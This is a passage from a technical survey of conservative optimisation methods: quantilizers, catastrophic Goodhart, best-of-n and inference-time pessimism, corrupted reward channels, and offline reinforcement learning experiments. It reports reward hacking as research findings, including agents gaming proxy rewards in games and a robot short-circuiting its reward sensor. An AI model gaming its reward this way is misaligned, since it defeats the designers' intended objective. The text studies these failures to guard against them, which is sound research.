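Taylor's bound assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only make things worse. Carey examined what happens without this assumption. Let k be the largest average hidden loss in the trusted behaviour. If hidden effects can only be harmful, the quantilizer's true reward is on average at least

(its average score) − k/q,

and the rule with the best guarantee is a quantilizer with a suitable q. With evenly spread scores and k = 0.001, the ideal q is about 0.045, which guarantees 0.96. At q = 0.01 the guarantee falls to 0.90, and with pure imitation (q = 1) it is only 0.50.

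Quantilizing is the wrong choice if hidden effects can be very good but never worse than some limit. Suppose the hidden loss is at most 0.2 and the highest score is 1. A maximiser is then guaranteed at least 0.8. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 is guaranteed only 0.75, because every action in its top tenth might have the full hidden loss while hidden benefits from other actions offset that loss in the trusted behaviour. Carey proves that the best guarantee in this case always comes from either maximising or imitating.

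If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Suppose 1% of a trusted person's actions do hidden harm of −100 and another 1% do hidden good of +100, so the two cancel on average. If the harmful actions rank in the top tenth and the beneficial ones don't, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected hidden loss of 10. MIRI reports Taylor's related finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

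### Quantilizers in three games

Carey also tested quantilizers on games with deliberately flawed proxy rewards. After ranking recorded human games by the proxy reward, Carey trained a network to imitate only the top fraction. This network was compared with one that imitated all the games and with a reinforcement learning system that maximised the proxy.

| Game | Recorded games | Proxy reward | True reward | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
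|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Time plus distance travelled | Much better at q = 0.01, little different otherwise |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

The maximisers gamed all three proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximisers in every game. But imitation did better than quantilization in two of them, so most of the protection there came from the human games, and ranking those games by the proxy slightly reduced the true reward. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore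 too strong.

Of the three games, Taylor's guarantee applies only to pinball, because trapping the ball can only lower the true reward. The theorem assumes that the system can sample from the trusted distribution itself, but Carey's networks had to learn it from recordings, and the top tenth of the pinball data is only 38 games. In Hopper, people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so a high proxy reward was a sign of a good game.

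### When the bound is too weak

The guarantee is relative to the trusted distribution D, so it is weak if the expected cost under D is already high. If that cost is 0.02, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a bound of 2, which is uninformative if the worst possible cost is 1. Keeping the bound at 0.1 would require q to be at least 0.2.

Repeated choices are a more serious problem. If a system quantilizes at each of ten steps with q = 0.1, each step can multiply an action's probability by ten, so a sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Suppose a trusted person picks uniformly at random among ten actions at each step, and one particular sequence of ten actions is disastrous. The person would produce that sequence once in ten billion attempts on average, but the quantilizer would produce it every time if each action in it had the highest score at its step.

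Ranking complete plans and quantilizing once brings the factor back to ten. Choosing step by step is also acceptable if the decisions are independent and the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each, because the expected total then rises at most tenfold. But harm may come from how the decisions combine. For example, a system that writes one word at a time could use only ordinary words and still produce instructions for a weapon. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to problems with many steps, assuming that costs are independent. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

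### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

A designer who knows more about the errors may not need a quantilizer. If the scores are right, sampling from the top tenth instead of taking the highest-scoring action only loses value. This can also be true when the scores are badly wrong, depending on how often very large errors occur.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as 1/t³ does. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like a normal distribution.

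With this score, the exponential factor in the best KL-penalised policy splits in two:

exp(η(V + X)) = exp(ηV) · exp(ηX).

If V and X are independent under the reference policy, the second factor doesn't affect how V is distributed, so the average true value is the same as if the designer had rewarded V itself with the same η. For example, if both are normal with mean 0, and V has variance 1 and X has variance 4, the average true value is η and the average error is 4η. Most of the score is error, but the average true value still grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed. Kwa and colleagues state this result for all light-tailed errors, but it strictly requires the average of exp(ηX) to be finite, which fails at large η if the tail is exactly exponential.

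Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that picks at random among responses that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent and its tail is lighter than any exponential, the average true value again grows without limit as the threshold rises. Quantilizing only lowers performance in the normal example, where a quantilizer gets an average true value of 0.78 at q = 0.1 and 1.19 at q = 0.01, while taking the best of a million responses gets about 2.2.

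Heavy-tailed errors reverse the conclusion. Suppose the reference policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t³, so an error above a million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy could produce errors above a million once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the reference policy would be about 0.0003. If the errors were normal with variance 1, the same change would give a divergence of about 5 million.

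A policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy by moving further into the tail. Almost all of its responses stay the same, so its true value barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Choosing only responses that score above a threshold has the same weakness. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises.

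A quantilizer with a moderate q can still do well. In the following example, one plan in a thousand exploits a flaw and outscores every other plan. The rest have correct scores, and their true values follow a standard normal distribution.

| q | Chance of an exploit | Average true value if exploits are worth 0 | Average true value if exploits are worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 | −0.01 |
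| 0.1 | 1% | 1.74 | 1.64 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.00 | −10.00 |

The best q depends on how bad the exploits are, which the designer may not know.

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will always find the catastrophic policies. Many other policies score highly, and which one emerges depends on the training process. A bounded score prevents the extreme case, but the bound can distort the objective. For example, a stock-trading system with clipped rewards may be penalized no more for a huge loss than for a moderate one.

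They examined two open-source reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chatbot. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. They also searched for strings that the larger model would wrongly score highly. A policy that used the best of these in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average score. A stronger search might still find a heavier tail.

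Even when the error is light-tailed, the true value can stop rising with the score if the error depends on the true value. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The score is right on average at every true value, but the highest scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle range, so the true value of the top-scoring responses levels off at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but that doesn't affect the argument.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why heavier optimisation reduced true performance in earlier experiments.

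### Choosing n when the reward model is imperfect

In best-of-n sampling, n has to be large enough to find a good response but small enough to avoid a badly misjudged one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out this trade-off in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* Let ε² be the average squared error of the reward model on the reference policy's responses. The cost bound applies because squared errors are never negative. On the response that best-of-n chooses, the average squared error is therefore at most nε² and the average error at most ε√n.

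The other part of the loss comes from failing to draw a good response. It depends on C, the ratio between a good policy's probabilities and the reference policy's, averaged over the good policy's responses. With true rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the total loss is at most of order

C/n + ε√n.

With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, this expression is 0.43 at n = 10, 0.15 at n = 50 and 1 at n = 10,000. No method can guarantee a loss below order ε√C, which is 0.02 here. Best-of-n cannot always reach that level, because for any n there are problems on which it loses at least order ε^(2/3).

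Best-of-n comes close to the optimum when the largest ratio between the two policies is about the same as the average ratio. This happens in tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. If the reference policy is right 20% of the time, a policy that gives only those right answers makes each of them five times as likely, so the average and largest ratios are both 5. A well-chosen n then makes further pessimism redundant for the worst-case rate, apart from a logarithmic factor.

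For other cases, Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism. This method draws a batch of responses, calculates a threshold from their scores, and accepts a response with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. This approximates the χ²-penalised policy, which raises no response's probability by more than a factor of 1 + η. Drawing more responses improves the approximation without loosening that limit, whereas a larger n always loosens it in best-of-n. With the right η, the loss is of order ε√C, the best any method can guarantee. But the right η depends on C and ε, which the designer may not know, and the method needs somewhat more samples than a well-tuned best-of-n.

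They compared pessimism with best-of-n on school mathematics, harder mathematics, and a mix of mathematics and chemistry questions, using one small language model and four reward models. Pessimism did better in eight of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, though often by less than the margin of error. On school mathematics, the difference was clearest with the weakest reward model, where pessimism raised accuracy by 0.9% and best-of-n lowered it by 5.6%. With one of the larger reward models, the methods were nearly equal on all three tasks.

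The comparison's setup favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues picked the best penalty strength for each combination but always gave best-of-n 8,192 responses. The comparison shows that pessimism protects against an excessive n. It is much less clear whether pessimism would beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n on these right-or-wrong tasks, and the theory predicts little difference.

### When other states reveal the reward

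Quantilizers are for designers who can't tell which high scores are false, but in some problems the system can find out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward differs from the true reward in certain states, called corrupt states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

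Without any assumption about how the observed rewards are corrupted, an agent cannot learn the true rewards. For every possible world, there is another in which all the true rewards are reversed and the corruption hides the reversal, so the agent observes the same thing in both. Everitt and colleagues conclude that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

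In an easier version of the problem, there are 100 states, at most two of which are corrupt. The agent can move to any state and stay there, and at least 20 states have a true reward of 0.8 or more. An agent that maximises the observed reward can still lose 0.99 per step, because it may settle in a corrupt state. A Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can lose just as much, because it never gets the data to tell corrupt states from sound ones.

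Random choice helps here. If the agent picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least 0.8, the chance of picking one with a falsely high reward is at most 2 in 22, so its expected true reward is at least 0.73 per step.

The agent can do better if it can learn about a state's reward while it is in other states. A person might assess the shower while the robot is in the laboratory, or the robot might learn from stories about what people value. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. They assume that a report can be false only if the agent receives it in a corrupt state. If at most two states are corrupt and the agent can observe the shower's reward from five states, at least three of the reports are correct, and a majority vote gives the right answer.

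An agent can provably learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than twice as many states as can be corrupt. Its average regret then shrinks to zero, so quantilizing would only reduce its performance. In the example with 100 states, quantilizing guarantees a reward of 0.73, while the average reward of an agent that learns the true rewards would approach the full reward of the best state.

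The proof gives little information about practical speed. Its bound on the learning time is about 21 billion steps for an environment with ten states, four actions and an average of at most five steps between any two states. The agent explores at random during that time, and the theorem doesn't cover irreversible harm because it assumes that no state is a trap. Majority voting also fails if the people giving feedback share a blind spot, because the agent then receives the same mistaken feedback whichever state it is in.

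### When the reference policy is a learned imitation

Quantilizers, best-of-n sampling and KL penalties all rely on a reference policy. Designers rarely have direct access to a trusted person's behaviour at every moment, so they train a model to imitate it. The guarantees are then relative to this model, which may imitate the person poorly in unfamiliar situations.

Suppose an imitator faces a situation unlike any in its training data and assigns 5% probability to a strange action that the trusted person would never take. A policy that always takes this action has infinite KL divergence from the person but only 3.0 from the imitator. If the action has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 also takes it every time. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* noted that language models learn partly from fiction, which can skew their predictions of what people would do.

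The pessimistic imitator in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* avoids this by assigning each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the person gives it. If one plausible model gives an action zero probability, so does the imitator. The probabilities can then add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. The paper proves that, if the imitator considers enough models, a KL penalty relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the trusted person. The rule becomes "Don't do anything I might never do", rather than a ban on only what the person would certainly never do.

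This protection depends on having a human the system can ask for help. When the plausible models disagree strongly, there may be no policy with a small KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator, and the system may need human help for as long as it encounters unfamiliar situations.

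## Experiments that remove or replace pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

The proofs about logged data mainly deal with overestimates caused by lucky samples. The learner in experiments is usually a neural network, which can also overestimate actions that never occur in the log. It assigns values to these actions too, and the log has no results to correct values that are too high.

Most of the methods in these experiments learn values with the same kind of update. When action a in state s gave reward r and led to state s′, the learner moves its value for a in s towards

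r + γ · value(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the new policy would take in s′ and γ is a discount factor, typically 0.99. The log may contain no example of a′ in s′. If the network's guess for it is too high, the update passes the error back to s, and later updates pass it back to earlier states. The policy then favours whichever actions are most overestimated, and the values can grow without limit while real performance collapses. Pessimistic methods prevent this by lowering the values of unfamiliar actions or by keeping the policy close to the logged behaviour.

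Many of the experiments use D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots. Its locomotion tasks involve a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". Each dataset contains random behaviour, the behaviour of a partly trained policy ("medium"), all the data collected while training that policy ("medium-replay"), or a mix of partly trained and expert behaviour ("medium-expert"). Scores are scaled so that 0 is random performance and 100 is expert performance.

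### Logs with more varied behaviour

Around 2019, several studies reported that ordinary reinforcement learning methods failed on fixed logs, and proposed keeping the policy close to the logged behaviour. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used much larger and more varied logs. They trained five agents on each of 60 Atari video games with DQN, an early deep learning method, and kept all the experience, about 50 million steps per agent, so each log ran from clumsy early play to skilled late play. They then trained new agents on the logs alone, with no penalty for unfamiliar actions.

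| Learner | Median score (fully trained DQN = 100) | Games in which it beat fully trained DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original settings | 83.4 | 17 |
| DQN with a newer optimiser | 111.9 | 41 |
| QR-DQN, which estimates the spread of returns | 118.9 | 45 |
| REM, which trains on random averages of many value estimates | 123.8 | 49 |

Changing the optimiser, which has nothing to do with caution, raised DQN's median score by 28 points. An ordinary method can evidently do badly on logged data for reasons that pessimism wouldn't address.

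Results depended heavily on the size and variety of the logs. With a random 10% of the data, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched fully trained DQN on most of the five games tested, but with 1% they did far worse. High-quality play was less important, since both methods still beat the best policy in the log on most games when the logs covered only the first tenth of training.

The Atari study shows that a learner can do well without pessimism, but not that adding pessimism wouldn't help, because its main comparisons included no pessimistic method. The closest test of pessimism was a preliminary trial on five games, in which using the lowest of several value estimates did substantially worse than using random averages of them. On three simulated robots, an ordinary method called TD3 also did about as well as BCQ, a method designed for offline use.

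Two years later, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, varied the data deliberately, in a framework they called ExORL. They collected a million steps in each environment with each of nine exploration methods, none of which used the reward for the task. One acted at random, and the others aimed for surprising states, wide coverage or a varied set of skills. Afterwards they labelled every step with the reward for a chosen task and trained five learners on the result:

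- plain imitation
- TD3+BC, which pulls the policy towards the logged actions
- CRR, which imitates only selected logged actions
- CQL, which lowers the values of actions outside the log
- plain TD3, with no offline safeguard.

Plain TD3 usually did best on these exploratory logs, and on a walking robot it stayed ahead as the amount of data varied from 100,000 to 10 million steps. TD3+BC did best when the log came from an agent trained on the task itself, as in D4RL. Even when only 25% of the log was exploratory and the rest was task-specific, TD3 did nearly as well on new tasks as with a fully exploratory log.

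Exploratory data also improved performance directly. Plain TD3's average score over four walker tasks was 106% higher with exploratory data than with a log from an agent trained only to stand. Most changes of algorithm improve scores on such benchmarks by much less.

These results fit the theory that a learner with good coverage of every policy doesn't need pessimism, but they bear most directly on one kind of conservatism. TD3+BC and imitation keep the policy close to the logged actions, and in an exploratory log those actions serve no purpose. A penalty based on counts would be small and nearly equal across actions in such a log, so it should cost much less. Yarats and colleagues also tuned the offline methods on a task-specific log, so a weaker pull towards the logged actions might have narrowed the gap. (CQL already had the weakest penalty they tried.)

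TD3 also has some pessimism built in. It keeps two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates in each update, a precaution against overestimation that was introduced for online learning. The experiment shows that varied data can make additional pessimism redundant for average return, but it doesn't test a learner with no pessimism.

### A perfect model of the environment

Some offline methods first use the log to train a model of the environment, a network that predicts the next state and reward. They then generate imagined experience, called rollouts, and train the policy on it. Each rollout starts from a logged state and follows the current policy for only a few steps, because the model's errors build up. These methods also train several models and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever their predictions differ, so that the policy doesn't exploit the models' errors.

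If model errors were the only problem, a perfect model would make the penalty unnecessary. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator and changing nothing else. Every penalty based on model uncertainty then falls to zero, so methods that differ only in how they calculate the penalty become identical. The table compares MOBILE, a leading method that uses such a penalty, with RAVL, the paper's alternative.

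| Log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
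| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With a perfect model, MOBILE's average score fell from 97 to 39. Its score collapsed on five of the nine logs and held up on two of the half-cheetah logs. RAVL's average rose from 94 to 96.

Cutting rollouts short causes the collapse. Suppose a robot moves along a row of numbered squares, the log covers squares 0 to 5, and each rollout lasts three steps.

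1. A rollout that starts on square 5 can reach square 6 after one step, square 7 after two and square 8 after three. No policy can reach square 8 sooner.
2. The step from square 7 to square 8 enters the training data, so the update for square 7 uses the network's value for square 8.
3. The rollout ends on square 8. The data therefore contain no action taken from there, and no update ever corrects its value.
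4. Suppose moving earns nothing and the network happens to value square 8 at 50. The updates then value a move to the right at 49.5 on square 7, 49.0 on square 6 and 48.5 on square 5. If staying on square 5 earns 0.1 per step, which is worth 10 in total, the policy heads for square 8 instead.
5. A network treats similar states alike, so raising the values of squares 5 to 7 tends to raise its guess for square 8 as well. The next round of updates then starts from a higher value.

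Sims and colleagues call states like square 8 edge-of-reach states. An ordinary online learner would reach the square, continue from there and learn that its value is zero.

They tested this explanation in a simple two-dimensional world with a perfect model, where rollouts lasted ten steps instead of the full 30. The learner improved at first, but its value estimates then rose without limit, and its final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. The learner succeeded when they supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training. In D4RL, imagined rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones. They would have had to be around 100 million for model errors to explain the exploding values.

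The penalties had worked because models' predictions tend to differ most on states far from the logged data, which is also where edge-of-reach states tend to be. Designers had added the penalty to guard against model errors, but in these benchmarks it mainly kept the policy away from states whose estimated values had never been checked. A designer who removed it because the model had become accurate would have removed the only protection against those unchecked values. So even if removing a penalty hurts performance, the penalty may not have been needed for its stated purpose.

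RAVL also uses pessimism, but applies it to values instead of model predictions. It trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate. The estimates are similar for states that appear often in training and diverge for edge-of-reach states, where nothing corrects them. Because the rollouts follow the current policy, RAVL can allow actions that differ greatly from the logged ones, provided the rollouts cover the states that follow. Sims and colleagues point out that models are unusually accurate on these benchmarks. With a poorer model, a designer might need both kinds of pessimism.

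### Training without a penalty

Longer rollouts offer another way to deal with unchecked values. If a rollout lasts H steps, the value of its first action is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) · r_H + γ^H · value(last state).

Only the last term depends on the network's estimate for the state where the rollout ends. At γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 95% after five steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. However, a longer rollout gives the model more steps in which to make errors.

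*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) presents Neubay, a method built on this idea. Neubay treats an ensemble of learned models as a rough posterior distribution and trains a policy to do well on average across them, with no uncertainty penalty.

The first example is a bandit with two arms. The logged data covers only one arm, which gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. An ensemble of reward models makes similar predictions for this arm, while its predictions for the other arm vary about ten times as much. With a large enough penalty, the system chooses the familiar arm on all 100 pulls, however good the other might be. Without a penalty, it learns a policy with memory, which tries the unknown arm for a while and then settles on the better one.

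Suppose the policy tries the unknown arm ten times and then always identifies the better arm. If the unknown arm gives a reward 10% of the time, the average total is 46, compared with 50 for staying with the familiar arm. If it gives a reward 90% of the time, the average total is 90. Trying the unknown arm is worthwhile when a bad pull loses half a point, but not when it could cause permanent harm. This approach also requires a system that can change its behaviour after it starts work, whereas the bandits in the earlier proofs allowed only one choice.

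In more realistic tasks, the full method works as follows:

1. Train 100 models of the environment on the log.
2. Start a rollout from a logged situation, together with the history that led to it, and use a single model throughout.
3. Continue until the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the log, or until the episode ends.
4. Train a policy with memory on a mixture of logged and imagined experience.

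The models also use layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals and keeps long chains of predictions from reaching absurd values. The 75th percentile of rollout length was typically 64 to 512 steps, whereas earlier methods with mild penalties usually stopped rollouts after one to five steps.

Ni and colleagues tested Neubay on 33 logs:

| Benchmark | Logs | Neubay | Best conservative model-based method |
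|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion, with narrower logs | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, manipulation with a robotic arm | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, navigation through a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The Neubay paper calls its method competitive with the leading conservative methods. That is fair for D4RL locomotion but overstates the results on AntMaze, where the best conservative method scored more than twice as high. Neubay had the highest average score on seven of the 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on three of them.

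Neubay's results depended strongly on the type of log. It was among the best methods on five of the 11 logs of low-quality behaviour and five of the seven logs of medium-quality behaviour with moderate coverage, but on only three of the 15 medium-quality logs with narrow coverage. This is consistent with the bandit example, since a system has most to gain from unfamiliar actions when the familiar ones are poor. The weakness on narrow logs also fits the coverage theorems, because such logs provide the models with little evidence about what lies outside them.

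Comparisons between published methods change many things at once. The most useful test of redundancy is an ablation in which Ni and colleagues added a penalty of varying strength to Neubay itself:

| Benchmark | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (three tasks) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
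| AntMaze (four tasks) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

(The last two rows leave out tasks with a score of zero.) On average, a light penalty made no difference in D4RL locomotion, and every penalty lowered the score elsewhere. However, Ni and colleagues chose the other settings for the version without a penalty and kept them fixed, which puts the penalised versions at a disadvantage.

The penalty also helped much more on some logs than the averages show. With the right penalty, the score rose from 54 to 106 on the hopper's medium log and from 25 to 48 on its random log. Each task needed a different strength, and Ni and colleagues found the best settings by testing policies in the real environment. A designer who can't do that will find it harder to choose the strength. The penalty is close to redundant for average return over the whole benchmark, but leaving it out could lose half the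 achievable score on a particular robot.

On some logs, Neubay's scores also varied much more between training runs than those of VIPO, the conservative method with the highest average on D4RL locomotion. Neubay's standard deviation over six runs was 23 points on the walker's medium log, 19 on its medium-replay log and 29 on the hopper's random log. VIPO's standard deviation never exceeded 2. Neubay had a higher average than VIPO on the two walker logs, but a designer who can train and deploy only one policy might reasonably choose VIPO.

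It is also unclear how much of Neubay's success comes from adapting after deployment, as in the bandit. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, the average score fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. Memory was essential in AntMaze, where the score fell from 43.2 to 1.3 without it. In the locomotion tasks, most of the benefit seems to come from long rollouts.

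### Is a stopping rule still conservatism?

Neubay has no penalty, but it still measures uncertainty and stops a rollout when the uncertainty gets too high. An earlier method, MOReL, also uses a threshold on disagreement between models. When a rollout crosses it, MOReL moves the system to an imaginary, inescapable state with a large penalty. This is conservative because any plan that leads to unfamiliar states gets a very low score.

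When a plan reaches unfamiliar states, Neubay stops the rollout but keeps the network's estimate of the rewards that would follow. Suppose this happens after ten steps and the estimate is 60. MOReL might replace the 60 with −100, whereas Neubay discounts the 60 to about 54 and adds it to the rewards so far, so the plan can still score well.

A stricter threshold makes MOReL treat more of the world as dangerous, but in Neubay it shortens the rollouts and gives more weight to the network's unchecked estimates. In tests by Ni and colleagues, this made Neubay less cautious. Lowering the threshold from the highest disagreement in the log to the 99th percentile reduced the average score on D4RL locomotion from 80 to 45, and lowering it to the 90th percentile reduced the score to 23. Severe overestimation consistently caused the failures.

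Neubay's threshold restricts which predictions the system learns from without lowering the value of going somewhere unfamiliar, so it isn't conservative by itself. But other parts of the method have some of the effect of a penalty. Ni and colleagues recommend giving logged experience between 50% and 95% of the weight in training, whereas conservative methods often use 5%. They describe a large share as a softened form of regularisation. They also make the policy's memory learn more slowly, which helps limit overestimation. Their experiments show that a system can often do without an explicit penalty if its designer controls errors in these ways.

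The best rollout length may depend on the penalty. Ni and colleagues cite ADM-v2, a concurrent method that keeps an uncertainty penalty and runs rollouts for entire episodes of up to 1,000 steps. These long rollouts helped most with a strong penalty and could reduce performance with a light one. A designer who removes the penalty may therefore need to shorten very long rollouts or lengthen short ones.

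### Training on the wrong reward

All the experiments so far used correct rewards for training. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that pessimism can give a great deal of protection against wrong rewards, though it isn't designed to. They replaced the rewards in existing logs with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then used five offline methods to train policies on the altered logs and measured how well those policies did the original task.

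A pessimistic learner treats any situation outside the log as very bad. Suppose a false reward gives the hopper −1 for every step it stays upright, so staying upright forever is worth −100 at γ = 0.99. If the log contains no falls and the learner values leaving the log at −200, it still keeps the hopper upright. But if the log contains falls that end the episode, with no further penalties, falling at once is worth about 0 and the learner prefers it.

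Li and colleagues therefore removed from the hopper and walker logs the steps in which the robot fell, then trained on wrong rewards. The table shows how many steps, out of a possible 1,000, the robot stayed up after training with ATAC, a provably pessimistic method.

| Log | Logged behaviour | True reward, full log | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
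| Hopper, random | 22 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Hopper, medium | 457 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 197 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |
| Walker, medium | 840 | 977 | 990 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |

On the medium logs, policies trained on false rewards stayed up longer than those trained on the true reward. But the false rewards don't fully explain the figures in the first row, because removing the falls raised the result from 79 to 567 steps even with the true reward. Removing the falls requires knowing that falling is bad, so the cleaned log contains information about the task that the false reward lacks. Li and colleagues also used scores under the true reward to choose the strength of pessimism separately for each log and reward.

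The effect varied between methods. On the walker's medium log, CQL kept the robot up for 991 steps with the true reward and for between 87 and 322 steps with the false ones. But it kept the robot up for only 130 steps with the true reward after the falls were removed, so the false rewards weren't the main cause of its failure. The decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return, has no explicit pessimism but was largely insensitive to the reward, so such insensitivity isn't proof of pessimism. On the hopper's medium log it kept the robot up for between 630 and 641 steps in every case, considerably fewer than ATAC.

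Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the log a survival instinct. They prove that a pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximising whatever reward it receives while staying where the log has data. Such a learner takes account of where its actions lead, whereas an imitator may copy a logged action that leads, several steps later, to a place the log doesn't cover. In a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, imitation failed, while Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration reached the key with each of the three false rewards.

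Good performance under a wrong reward requires three conditions:

- The log covers what an optimal policy would do.
- The learner is pessimistic enough to avoid leaving the log even when the reward encourages it.
- Among policies that stay within the log, those that do best on the wrong reward are also nearly best on the true one.

Li and colleagues call the last condition a positive data bias. It holds if an optimal policy produced the log, because staying within the log then requires behaving optimally. It can also hold for logs of poor behaviour if longer episodes tend to be better, as when a supervisor stops a robot that is about to cause damage. In the grid world, episodes that touched the lava ended early, while episodes that reached the key could continue forever.

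The half-cheetah logs lack this advantage because every episode lasts 1,000 steps, whether the robot runs well or badly. On the medium log, CQL scored 57 with the true reward. With each of the false rewards it scored about 43, which is roughly what plain imitation achieves. On the random log, its score fell from 31 to between −5 and 1. Goal-directed manipulation tasks can have a positive bias, but in the benchmark Li and colleagues used, it appeared only after they changed the environment to end an episode once the robot succeeded.

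Staying safe has weaker requirements than performing well. The log must contain only safe states, and some policy must be able to stay among them. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 logs from a safety benchmark by deleting every step that incurred a safety cost and then training ordinary pessimistic methods on the rest, with the true reward. ATAC, one of these methods, stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, including one where it was exactly at the limit. The best specialised safety method for each task stayed within it on seven, although those methods used the full logs and knew the limit. But on the four tasks that involved circling, ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues call offline reinforcement learning "intrinsically safe" when its data are safe, which overstates these results.

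The protection also applies to any other behaviour in the log. If the log records biased decisions about patients or job applicants, a pessimistic learner will tend to stay close to them, and relabelling the data with a fairer reward may not change this. Li and colleagues warn that when the data is biased against the designer's intentions, even the correct reward may not lead to the right behaviour.

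Varied logs weaken the survival instinct because the learner has more ways to stay within the data, including bad ones. On the medium-replay logs for the hopper and walker, which mix many policies, methods trained on false rewards generally did worse than those trained on the true reward. Exploratory data of the kind Yarats and colleagues collected can make pessimism redundant for average return, but it also makes the result depend more on the right reward. A designer who doubts the reward may therefore do better with a narrow log of good behaviour and a pessimistic learner, even if a broader log would give a higher score with a correct reward.

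## Experiments on impact penalties

Pessimism kept robots upright under false rewards by keeping them in states that appeared in the logs. An impact penalty needs neither a log of good behaviour nor the trusted distribution of actions that a quantilizer requires. It penalizes an agent for changing its surroundings, on the assumption that people have already arranged them roughly as they like.

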